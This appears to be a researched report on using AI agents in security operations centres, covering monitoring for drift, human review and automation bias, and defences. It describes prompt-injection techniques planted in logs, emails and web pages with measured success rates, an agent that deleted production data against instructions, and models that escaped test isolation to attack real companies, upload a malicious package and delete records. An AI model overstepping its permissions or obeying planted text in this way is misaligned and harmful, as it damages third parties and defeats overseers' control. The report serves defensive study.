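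Because a language model's output varies by chance, the SOC should also run the old version twice on the same cases. If 2% of its verdicts change between the two runs, a change of 2.4% after an update may also be due to chance. Comparing verdicts will miss changes in the agent's reasoning or advice that leave the verdict the same. Rerunning the cases every week would help to catch changes the vendor has not announced. Old cases do not show how the system handles new attacks, so *RADE* also recommends testing each update on fresh examples.

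Software can also monitor the data itself for changes. This is attractive in malware detection because reliable verdicts often arrive too late for error rates to give a timely warning, according to *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026). In *FIRCE* (2026), Barrett, Li and colleagues built an intrusion detector that measures how uncertain its predictions are and starts retraining when the traffic no longer resembles what it learned from. It worked on ten internet-connected devices under simulated drift. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) reports that sudden changes are easier to detect this way than gradual ones. However, a change in the data does not necessarily mean that the detector is making more errors. If a company opens an office in Singapore, its sign-in data will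 change without the detector becoming any worse at spotting intruders. Retraining also needs fresh examples with correct verdicts, and *Trident* (2026) describes expert labelling as effective but slow and costly.

When a breach is discovered, the SOC should reopen related cases. If the Lisbon company learns in September that somebody stole its payroll in February, analysts can search the closed alerts for the same address, device and account. They should also look for alerts that the AI closed for the same reason, such as "the employee is probably travelling", since one mistaken assumption may have hidden several attacks. The search can't prevent the first theft, but it may stop others still under way, and it lets analysts correct false examples in the training data. It depends on old records, so if the company deletes its logs after 90 days, the evidence from February will be gone.

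These measures prevent harm only if somebody acts on the results. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, summarise three workshops that NIST held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Workshop participants complained that there were no trusted standards for monitoring AI and that it was often unclear what to do when monitoring revealed a problem. A SOC can decide its response in advance. For example, if the result of an audit or a planted test crosses a set limit, the AI could stop closing that type of alert and pass every one to an analyst until the team has found the cause.

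### Evidence from working SOCs

The best field evidence comes from Sophos, whose model processed about 3.1 million live alerts over six months and closed 61% of them. From the sample that analysts checked, Turcotte and colleagues estimate a false-negative rate of 1.36%, or less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. A false negative here means an alert that analysts would have investigated, and many of those turn out to be harmless. In all but two cases, the event behind a wrongly closed alert also triggered other alerts that the model handled correctly.

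Those two cases matter most here. Somebody reported both events afterwards, and Sophos traced them to alerts its analysts had mislabelled. The company corrected the records, but Turcotte and colleagues do not credit the audit with finding either event, or report whether the attackers had done any harm by then. They also do not describe any occasion when the audit revealed a decline and led Sophos to change the model. The audit did give the company a continuing estimate of its misses, which few SOCs seem to have.

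No published case appears to show monitoring that caught a decline in a security AI's performance and led to a correction before harm occurred. Such cases may well exist unpublished, since companies have little reason to publicise problems they fixed in time. Research on the subject also rarely takes place in working SOCs. Ndichu and colleagues found that few of the 87 core studies they reviewed tested a system in the field. A company like Sophos could fill some of the gap by publishing how often its audit results crossed a limit, what it changed as a result, and whether any of the attacks involved had already succeeded.

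## Human oversight: what reviewers catch and what they miss

An audit finds the AI's mistakes after they have taken effect. To stop mistakes sooner, security agencies and the World Economic Forum also want a person to be able to approve an action before it happens or override it soon afterwards. This helps only if the person notices that the AI is wrong. In a randomised trial by Microsoft, security analysts missed almost half of one kind of error.

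### Approval, override and later audit

A person who reviews an agent's decision, such as disabling the clerk's account in Lisbon, has a different task depending on whether they are approving it, overriding it or auditing it later.

| What the reviewer needs | Approval | Override | Later audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The evidence of an attack, and what the action would interrupt, such as the payroll | A notice that the agent has acted, what it changed and how to restore it | The original logs, without the agent's verdict |
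| Time | A few minutes, before the attacker finishes | A few minutes, before the side effects become lasting | No hurry on any one case, but many hours in total |
| Skill | Weighing the evidence against the cost of the action | Spotting a wrong action among many right ones, and undoing it safely | Investigating a case from the beginning |
| Authority | To refuse, or to approve at 3 a.m. without waiting for a manager | To reverse the action and switch off the agent | To reopen cases and change what the agent may close |

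Reviewers can approve or override the agent only when it acts. If it dismisses the sign-in as a holiday trip, they have nothing to approve or reverse, and only an audit might find the mistake. In the standard terms set out in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people make an error of commission when they follow incorrect advice and an error of omission when they miss a problem that the automated aid did not flag. Requiring approval for every lockout gives a company some protection against wrongful lockouts but none against missed attacks.

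The arrangements also differ when nobody responds: the account stays open if the system needs approval to lock it, but stays locked if the system acts first and relies on a person to override it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reproduces a well-known scale of ten levels of automation. At a level between these two, the computer gives a person limited time to veto an action before carrying it out. If nobody is watching the screen, for example at 3 a.m., the veto period only delays the action.

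### Microsoft's phishing trial

The trial in which the Microsoft agent caught all 11 malicious emails was mainly about the people using it. Bono randomly assigned 167 external security analysts to three groups. The 52 analysts in the control group sorted reported emails in random order without AI. The 56 in the "aware" group saw the agent's verdict on each email, could read its explanation, and had a queue that began with the emails it called malicious. The 59 in the "blind" group had a queue in the same order but did not know that an agent had arranged it.

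Each analyst judged 25 emails, using screenshots, the message text, a list of links and cleaned-up attachments. Pay depended on speed and accuracy combined, and a correct answer on a malicious email earned four times as many points as a correct answer on a harmless one.

Because the agent had made no mistakes on these emails, Bono planted some. To create a false negative, Bono changed a correct verdict of malicious to harmless and attached a suitable explanation. For example, Bono gave a fake Microsoft 365 message the explanation from a genuine one. Each queue contained one planted false negative and one planted false positive, which gave the agent an apparent precision and recall of 80%. Bono told the aware group that the agent's malicious verdicts were right about 80% of the time and its harmless verdicts about 95%.

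The headline figure is that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. It assumes that the agent makes no errors and that the SOC lets it close every email it classifies as harmless, so analysts see only the rest. The analysts in the trial reviewed the whole queue, and Bono calculated the figure afterwards from their answers on the flagged emails. The factor falls to 3.1 if the agent's precision and recall are 80% and malicious emails make up 20% of reports instead of 12%. Bono attributes 83% of the 6.5-fold gain to the shorter queue and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations. A shorter queue would help even without the verdicts and explanations, because analysts would no longer spend most of their time on harmless emails.

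The other headline is an F1 score up to 77% higher. With precision *P* and recall *r*,

F1 = 2*Pr* / (*P* + *r*).

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. If an analyst called all 93 emails in Bono's collection malicious, recall would be 100%, but precision would be only 12% and F1 21%. The table gives the trial's averages, again assuming that analysts see only flagged emails. The last row gives the agent's score with no analyst involved, which follows from the assumptions.

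| | Control group | With an agent that makes no errors | With an agent at 80% precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 42% | 100% | 88% |
| Recall | 79% | 88% | 70% |
| F1 | 53% | 93% | 77% |
| F1 of the agent alone | – | 100% | 80% |

The analysts did much better with the agent than without it, but in both scenarios the agent would have scored higher alone. With the less accurate agent, recall was nine points below the control group's. After Bono adjusted for the analysts' experience, the gap was four points and not statistically significant, though still slightly more than the three points Bono gives as an example of an acceptable change.

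The next table shows how often analysts were wrong across the whole queue.

| Agent's verdict | Analyst's error | Aware group | Control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | Called the email harmless | 12% | 18% | 0.367 |
| Harmless, correct | Called the email malicious | 14% | 35% | 0.009 |
| Malicious, planted error | Called the email malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Harmless, planted error | Called the email harmless | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

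Analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed 46% of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% in the control group. This is the clearest measurement of automation bias among security analysts. Trusting the agent also helped these analysts, who raised far fewer false alarms than the control group on emails it had rightly cleared.

Bono concludes that analysts did not "rubber-stamp" the agent's malicious verdicts, partly because the aware group accepted the planted false positives only slightly more often than the control group. But each analyst saw only one planted false positive, so the results are compatible with an acceptance rate anywhere from about 13 percentage points lower in the aware group to 25 points higher. The aware group also spent 53% longer on malicious emails, which is better evidence for Bono's view.

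The aware group took an average of 2.8 minutes over a malicious email and 1.8 over a harmless one, compared with 1.9 and 2.4 in the control group. The paper gives these times in seconds, but its totals for the whole queue, 50.5 and 56.9, must be minutes because nobody could open the files for 25 emails and judge them in under a minute.

Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent. The trial used few emails, and the planted false negatives came from only ten malicious messages. The agent had caught these messages, and the ones it really misses are probably harder for people to recognise, so the control group's 17% may be too optimistic. The order of the emails may also explain part of the difference between 46% and 17%, because the planted false negative always came after the flagged emails in the aware group's queue but could come anywhere in the control group's. The blind group's results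 could separate the effect of the order from that of the verdict, but Bono does not report how many planted errors that group missed.

### The cost of checking 10,000 emails

If 12% of 10,000 reported emails are malicious, an agent with 80% precision and 80% recall flags 1,200 emails, of which 960 are malicious and 240 are harmless. It clears the other 8,800, including 240 malicious ones.

If analysts review the 8,800 cleared emails and see the agent's verdicts, they catch about 130 of the 240 malicious ones and miss about 110, or 46%. At 1.8 minutes per email, the review takes 264 hours, or about two hours for each malicious email caught. The analysts also wrongly flag 14% of the harmless emails, or about 1,200. Without the verdicts, they would catch about 199 malicious emails and miss about 41, but they would need about 350 hours and would wrongly flag about 3,000 harmless emails.

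| Arrangement | Malicious emails caught, of 1,200 | Harmless emails wrongly flagged | Hours spent on cleared emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 960 | 240 | 0 |
| Analysts review flagged emails only | 845 | 130 | 0 |
| Analysts review everything and see all verdicts | 975 | about 1,330 | 264 |
| Analysts see verdicts on flagged emails but not on cleared ones | 1,044 | about 3,130 | 350 |

In the first two rows, analysts who review the flagged emails remove 110 false alarms but also dismiss 115 malicious emails that the agent had judged correctly. The trial's scoring counts a malicious email four times as much as a harmless one, so by that measure the review does more harm than good. Review would be more useful with a less precise agent, and the benefit and harm would roughly balance if half the flagged emails were harmless.

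These numbers are rough because the error rates come from one trial with a different mix of emails. Only 2.7% of the cleared emails in the example are malicious, compared with 5% in the trial, and analysts may become less watchful when attacks are rarer. The external analysts were also unfamiliar with Microsoft's ordinary email, so a company's own staff would probably raise fewer false alarms.

Microsoft's product already closes emails it classifies as harmless without showing them to analysts. Bono defends this by arguing that reviewing them takes a lot of time and achieves little, since analysts mostly agree with the agent's verdicts. The point about time is strong, because analysts who can find 845 malicious emails among 1,200 flagged ones should review those before spending 264 hours looking for another 130.

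Analysts' agreement with the verdicts is a weaker argument for dropping the review. Analysts who saw the verdicts still caught more than half of the planted false negatives, which in the example raises the share of malicious emails caught from 70% to 81%. Seeing the verdict probably also explains some of their agreement, which is a reason to hide the verdict as well as to drop the review.

Hiding the agent's verdict works only if analysts cannot tell which emails it cleared, so the SOC would have to mix in some that the agent had flagged. A reasonable compromise is to audit a sample this way, paying extra attention to emails such as requests to change a supplier's bank details. An employee has already found each of these emails suspicious, so a miss mainly endangers colleagues who received the same message, but it also endangers the employee if the SOC replies that the email is safe.

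### How analysts use AI at work

Analysts in a trial must judge every email, but at work they choose when to use an AI system and what to ask it. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire put to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts mostly used it to understand technical material and improve their writing, and they made the important decisions themselves. Ndichu and colleagues report that about 31% of the questions concerned commands, such as what a suspicious line of code does, and 22% concerned writing or editing text. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study*, a summary by Australia's national science agency, concludes that analysts preferred evidence and context that helped them make their own decisions.

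The setup partly explains this pattern, because GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's internal systems and company policy prohibited analysts from giving it confidential data, so it could rarely have judged a whole case. The researchers studied the questions, not the effect of the answers. An analyst who keeps the final decision can still get it wrong after accepting a mistaken explanation of a command.

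The companion in the university SOC proposed verdicts and actions, and analysts corrected some of them. Banstola and colleagues found that almost all of these corrections made the response milder. Analysts often deleted the recommended action but never added one, and they made the verdict more serious in only two cases. They kept the companion's advice to do nothing in all 38 cases it called benign.

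This may have been the right response in all 38 cases, since most alerts in a university are harmless. But it means these reviewers acted almost entirely as a check on unnecessary action. Analysts also rarely questioned the companion. In 91 of the 108 cases, they sent it no message after the opening request. They usually kept its draft almost whole or rewrote much of it, rather than correcting parts of it.

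Banstola and colleagues are somewhat reassured that the analysts were suspicious at first and that one of them caught an invented web address. They add that the companion was not an official tool and that analysts used it at their own risk. If managers had approved it, analysts might have checked it less carefully.

Many analysts may not want to share decisions with AI. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts about two stages of incident response. The analysts preferred work that was either entirely human or fully automated and had little interest in a mix of the two. Approving an AI's work is such a mix, because the machine does most of the work and a person has to take responsibility for the result. The survey did not measure performance, but analysts who dislike this task may be more likely to treat it as a formality.

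A second reviewer is a common safeguard, but it adds less if both reviewers consult the same model, because they may make the same mistake when the model is wrong. Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, gave six security tasks to 21 master's students, 11 without AI and 10 who could use any language model. The AI group did better on most of the easy and medium tasks; 88% recognised one legitimate email, compared with 18% of the other group. The AI group's answers were also more alike. When the students matched defences to threats, everyone in the AI group paired redundancy with ransomware, while the other group's choices were spread across all four threats.

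Pekaric and colleagues also report that students who scored higher on a questionnaire about recovering from stress did better with AI (a rank correlation of 0.92). The evidence is weak because it comes from ten people with very similar questionnaire scores. The researchers were concerned about automation bias, but the study did not measure it because they planted no AI errors.

### Automation bias in other fields

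*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%.

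In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. In 29 others, correct advice fixed a mistake. Time pressure did not make them follow wrong advice more often, but when they did follow it under time pressure, their errors were larger. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it is not comparable with the 46% in the phishing trial.

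People can also trust AI too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then showed them advice and let them change their answers. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% among young people from the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials.

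The researchers suggest that military education explains the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, but the cadets were also better at the task before they saw any advice, scoring 77% in practice against 52% for the public. For a SOC, the result is a reason not to train people simply to distrust AI, since they might reject more of its correct verdicts without catching many more mistakes.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, likewise reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to check. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always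 highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Replacing a mediocre agent with an excellent one might therefore reduce the total number of mistakes but increase the share that reviewers miss.

Adding a person does not always improve on the AI, either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a medical trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. But they did not clearly outperform the AI alone, much like the analysts in Microsoft's trial.

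### Remedies for over-reliance

One remedy is to make people record their own judgement before they see the AI's verdict. This is a form of "cognitive forcing", which means interrupting the habit of accepting advice automatically. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, summarises experiments in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more reliably than explanations did. Most of these experiments tested single decisions in a laboratory. In a study of 373 people who judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent, none of three cognitive forcing measures reduced bias.

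Deciding first probably works partly because people stick to what they have said. In a small laboratory study of visual puzzles, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), when participants disagreed with the AI, their odds of adopting its answer fell by 42% for each extra point of confidence in their first answer, rated on a five-point scale. This protects confident experts from bad advice but also makes confident beginners harder to correct. Singh and colleagues note that cognitive forcing can lead people to rely on AI too little.

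An analyst who investigates every case before reading the agent's report saves almost no time. A SOC could instead hide the agent's verdict in a random tenth of cases, which would give up about a tenth of the time saved and produce independent judgements to compare with the agent's. It could hide the verdict more often where a mistake would do serious harm, such as before disabling a senior manager's account.

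Across five studies with 731 people that *AI Watchdog* cites, explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking the explanation took less effort than solving the task alone. In the phishing trial, the planted errors came with fluent, plausible explanations, which could have made the errors more convincing. An explanation such as "the sender's domain is legitimate" helps only if the analyst can quickly confirm it from another source. In the university SOC, screenshots let analysts do this for individual facts.

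Showing analysts the agent's confidence might direct their attention to doubtful cases, but *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) finds little research on how such signals affect their decisions. A confidence score can also mislead analysts, because they have even less reason to check a real attack if the agent has labelled it benign with 99% confidence.

A SOC can test its reviewers with planted errors, as Bono did. If it adds 20 safe imitations of malicious emails to a month's queue, each wrongly labelled "harmless", reviewers who behave like the trial's aware group will miss about nine, and those who behave like the control group will miss three or four. The test also reminds reviewers that the agent makes mistakes. Managers should tell reviewers that such tests take place, but not which emails are planted. They should also avoid punishing individual misses,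 because reviewers who fear punishment may call every email malicious.

### When approval is too slow

Waiting for approval gives an attacker extra time. In the university study, analysts took a median of 11.5 minutes to close a case after loading it into the companion, and a quarter of cases took more than 27.9 minutes. These times include interruptions, but not the wait before an analyst picked up the case. If approval came only at the end of such an investigation, an attacker who needed 20 minutes to copy the payroll would finish before it in at least a quarter of cases.

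Approval does not have to wait for a full investigation, though. The aware group in the phishing trial needed less than three minutes to judge a malicious email. A SOC that sends containment requests and the supporting evidence to an on-call analyst might get an answer almost as quickly. Much of the delay comes from queues and staffing, which a company can change. The argument against waiting for approval is much stronger for malware that encrypts files within seconds, because no reviewer can respond that fast.

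For those attacks, the agent can contain the threat first with an action that is easy to reverse, and a person can review it afterwards. Let *P* be the agent's precision, *L* the loss that it prevents by acting at once instead of waiting for approval, and *C* the cost of a wrongful containment until somebody reverses it. Acting first is worthwhile when

*PL* > (1 − *P*)*C*.

At a precision of 80%, acting first is better unless a wrongful containment costs more than four times the loss that a correct one prevents. At 10%, the precision of the Lisbon company's detector, acting first is better only if the loss prevented is more than nine times the cost of a wrongful containment. If software locked an account after each of the detector's 400 monthly alerts, it would lock out legitimate users 360 times a month. An agent that investigated the alerts first and had a precision and recall of 80% would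 lock out 32 attackers and eight legitimate users.

Because *C* depends on the action, the agent could end the clerk's session at once and ask for approval before it disables the account.

In a few of the university's cases, the firewall had blocked the traffic or somebody had disabled the account before the analyst finished, so reviewing an action afterwards can fit into a SOC's routine. These cases don't show how many fast attacks such blocks stop or how much legitimate traffic they interrupt. No published trial appears to have compared containing live attacks immediately with waiting for approval.

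Even reversible containment stays in place until somebody reverses it. In the phishing trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdict accepted about half of its planted false positives. At that rate, about four of the eight legitimate users in Lisbon would stay locked out after review. Users can at least complain, but if the agent wrongly cuts off a server, nobody may notice until a nightly job fails.

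The company could make each containment expire after 30 minutes unless an analyst renews it. This limits the harm of a wrongful lockout, but if the analyst is busy with another attack, it also lets a real intruder back in. A safer rule would let low-risk containments expire and send the rest to a second person on call who has the authority to decide and enough information to disagree with the agent.

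## Failures that defensive AI and its safeguards can introduce

Attackers can influence both AI agents and the people who review them, because both rely on evidence that attackers partly write. Defensive AI can also do harm without an attacker's help, and so can the tests and approvals meant to make it safe. Some of these failures have happened in operation, others only in tests, and a few are still predictions.

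### Planted text in emails and logs

The log entry for the sign-in from Singapore includes details the person signing in can choose, such as the username they typed and the description their browser sent. If an AI agent reads the entry, an attacker can use those details for prompt injection, which means planting text in an AI's input to change what the AI does. The text might lead the agent to dismiss the sign-in or to lock out the finance director instead of the intruder.

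David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why language models are vulnerable to prompt injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form becomes a command to a database. Programmers can prevent it because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model receives its instructions and outside data as one run of text, with no built-in boundary between them, and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark outside text as data, or train a model to prioritise its operator's instructions. Both make attacks harder, but David C thinks a complete fix may never be possible. Blocking known phrases is a weak defence because attackers can reword them endlessly.

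In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested whether text planted in synthetic security logs could mislead GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model. In each test, they added text to 120 malicious entries and asked the model to classify them, summarise them or recommend a response. Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never changed a classification, but text written to look like a note from security staff led the model to call 68% of the malicious entries benign. When the text imitated the layout of the logs, 96% of the summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. Software that checked only for an explicit "benign" label would have missed these summaries because they didn't contain one.

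Simple defences lowered the average success rate of planted text from 26.6% to 11.8%. That average covers four kinds of text, including one that never worked and one that rarely did, but a real attacker would use the most effective kind. The defence with the lowest average marked untrusted fields and limited the model to fixed answers. Against it, false claims of authority, the most effective kind, still succeeded in 33% of classifications, 38% of summaries and 20% of recommendations. Those claims had succeeded in only 15% of classifications when the fields were marked but the answers were not limited, so adding a layer of defence does not always help.

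Newer models do better, though the improvement varies by model. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) built fake login pages with planted text and asked four models whether each page was phishing. They then added similar text to 25 real phishing pages, all of which the models had recognised without the text. Their defence marks the page as untrusted, gives the model a list of the brand's genuine addresses, and checks that the answer has the right format. They also ran the defence on 250 legitimate websites.

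| Model | Attack success on fake pages, simple prompt | Same, with defence | Attack success on real pages, simple prompt | Same, with defence | Legitimate sites flagged, simple prompt | Same, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 0.3% | 52.0% | 8.9% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 26.1% | 70.2% | 25.8% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 61.7% | 77.8% | 48.0% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
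| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 36.7% | 67.1% | 20.4% | 6.5% | 25.2% |

With GPT-5, the defence nearly eliminated successful attacks on the fake pages, but about one in 11 attacks still worked on the real ones. With Gemma, the defence flagged a quarter of the legitimate sites. Koide and colleagues count a refusal or an unreadable answer as a successful attack, since either can break an automated system. A SOC can reduce the harm by sending all pages that produce either response to an analyst, but an attacker could then flood the analysts with work.

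*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in a test on emails, one kind of planted instruction succeeded 12.3% of the time against Grok-3, 4.2% against GPT-4o and 1.3% against Claude Sonnet 4. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even low rates like these pose a risk because an attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5% chance each time would have an even chance of at least one success after 139 attempts.

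In practice, attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time at least once in 200 attempts. If attempts were independent, the success rate would have reached 98% after 20. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%, and in a restricted coding environment none of 200 attempts worked. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its later model Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition. The competition's tasks did not come from a SOC, and its participants could see more of the agent's work than most real attackers can. Repeated attempts leave traces, so David C advises organisations to log what the model reads and writes and to investigate failed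 tool calls.

Criminals and spies are already trying prompt injection against defenders. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes prototype malware containing text aimed at AI analysis tools, but the text failed against the models the researchers tried. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a more elaborate attempt, in which a program that steals data from Macs contains 38 fake error messages meant to make an AI tool abandon its analysis. SentinelLABS links the program to North Korea with high confidence but doesn't report that it fooled any AI tool.

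Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime, found phishing emails padded with hidden passages from an Adidas newsletter and a romance novel. The padding makes the message resemble ordinary mail and contains no instructions to the model. Marking it as untrusted data would therefore not be enough, since the model is supposed to weigh the message's content. Sublime's software caught both emails. Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen different cases in one week, and added, "We did not see it work." That is somewhat reassuring, but a vendor is also less likely to notice an email that fools its filter.

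### Agents with too many permissions

A successful injection does more damage if the agent can act. David C says the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. An agent that can only read logs might give a wrong verdict or leak what it has read. One that can also disable accounts, delete files and sign in to other systems could lock out staff, destroy evidence of a theft or let the intruder into the payroll system.

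An agent can also do this kind of damage by mistake. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) mentions a technology company whose agent deleted production data while trying to fix a problem, despite instructions not to guess or run destructive commands. The agent was not a security tool, but it was in live operation, and the case shows why it is safer to withhold a permission than to instruct an agent not to use it. Faulty security software has also blocked legitimate users, as in the Microsoft and Cloudflare cases. The risks that a SOC agent will delete evidence, or that an intruder will use one to reach other systems, seem so far to be predictions.

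*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) considers an attacker who plants text in logs to make an AI system recommend action against a healthy machine. In a factory, this could stop production and endanger people. In the proposed design, software screens the model's input and output, then matches the recommendation to a command on an approved list. It never runs the model's output directly.

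An agent limited to a list of approved commands can still use them on the wrong target. If "isolate a computer" is on the list, planted text might lead the agent to isolate the payroll server. The list should therefore include which machines and accounts each command may affect. For example, the agent might be allowed to isolate office laptops on its own but need a person's approval to isolate any server.

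David C recommends that a model handling text from an outsider should have no more privileges than the outsider has. Taken literally, this would stop most SOC agents from containing anything, because nearly every log they read includes text from outsiders. The company could get most of the benefit of this restriction by splitting the work. A model with no tools reads the log and fills in a short form with its verdict and the account concerned. Ordinary software then checks that the account matches the one named in the original alert before passing on a request to end the session. Text planted in the log could still change the verdict, but it could no longer redirect the action to a different account.

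Evidence needs separate protection. An agent doesn't need permission to delete logs to investigate a theft, and the SOC can keep a second copy of the logs where the agent cannot change it. The SOC also needs a record of the agent's own actions. Tsegai and colleagues built a system in which agents write their findings to a ledger that they can add to but not edit, so a reviewer can see what each agent had found before the verdict.

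Permissions also tend to accumulate, a risk that Crowell & Moring highlight in their summary of the six agencies' guidance. If the Lisbon company gives its agent access to the payroll system for one case in March and nobody revokes it, an attacker who manipulates the agent in September can use that access. Permissions that expire when a case closes would prevent this. No published trial appears to compare SOC agents with narrow and broad permissions, but the reasoning for narrow permissions is strong because a manipulated agent cannot use access it does not have, unless it gets around the access controls.

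### Shared dependence on one model or vendor

Suppose 1,000 companies use defensive AI models, and each model has a 1% chance of failing seriously in a given year. On average, ten companies a year are affected, whether they all use the same model or are divided among ten. But if they all use the same one, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 lose it at once, perhaps while attackers exploit the gap in their defences. The CrowdStrike outage was not an AI error, but it showed how widely one security vendor's fault can spread.

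Customers can also lose access to a working model. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, access to those two models stopped on 12 June 2026 after a US government export-control directive, and Anthropic said it was working to restore it. No published account describes a SOC suffering an incident as a result, but a SOC that had built its investigations around either model would have had to switch to another or investigate manually.

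Going back to manual work during an AI outage may be impractical. IBM's agents handle about 95% of the daily investigations in its managed security service. If people do the other 5%, an outage would leave them with 20 times their usual number of cases. A SOC this reliant on AI needs a list of the alerts that matter most, fixed rules that can contain the most common attacks without a language model, and practice working without its agents. A contract with a second vendor helps only if that vendor's product runs on a different model.

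A second model can also catch attacks that the first one misses, provided that the two make different mistakes. Let *m* be the share of attacks that each model misses and *ρ* the correlation between their misses. If the SOC investigates whenever either model raises an alert, the share that gets past both is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

If two models each miss 10% of attacks, the pair misses 1% when their errors are unrelated, 5.5% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and 10% when they always miss the same attacks.

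The competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran suggests that different models' failures can be substantially correlated when someone is attacking them. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against models from several companies. Participants could adapt a successful attack from one model to another, which may exaggerate the overlap, although real attackers can do the same. But the researchers also published 95 attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen model and on none of the closed models. Using two models is therefore likely to stop some attacks, but with more false alarms and the expense of a second model. Evidence that it reduces failures in working SOCs is lacking.

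### Tests that reached real systems

A test can cause an incident if it is connected to real systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests of the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. These tests were not SOC pilots, and the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic includes with its released models.

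In each exercise, a model had to retrieve a secret from a machine belonging to a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

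Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and the Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have occurred if the isolation had worked as intended. A SOC that stages attacks or tries out an agent should therefore enforce isolation outside the AI system and check it before every test. Staff can block outgoing connections at the network, try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment, and begin only if the attempt fails. The test should use accounts and passwords that work nowhere else. An alarm on outgoing traffic is also worthwhile, because searching the records afterwards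 may come too late or miss something. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It did not find the fourth, which dated from January, until August.

Isolation can fail even when nobody misconfigures it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment. Testers also sometimes want a live connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions there. A SOC that needs a live connection can allow traffic only to a short list of addresses. An agent in shadow mode needs to see live data, but it can work from a copy of the logs with no route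 back to the systems that produced them.

### Safeguards that mislead

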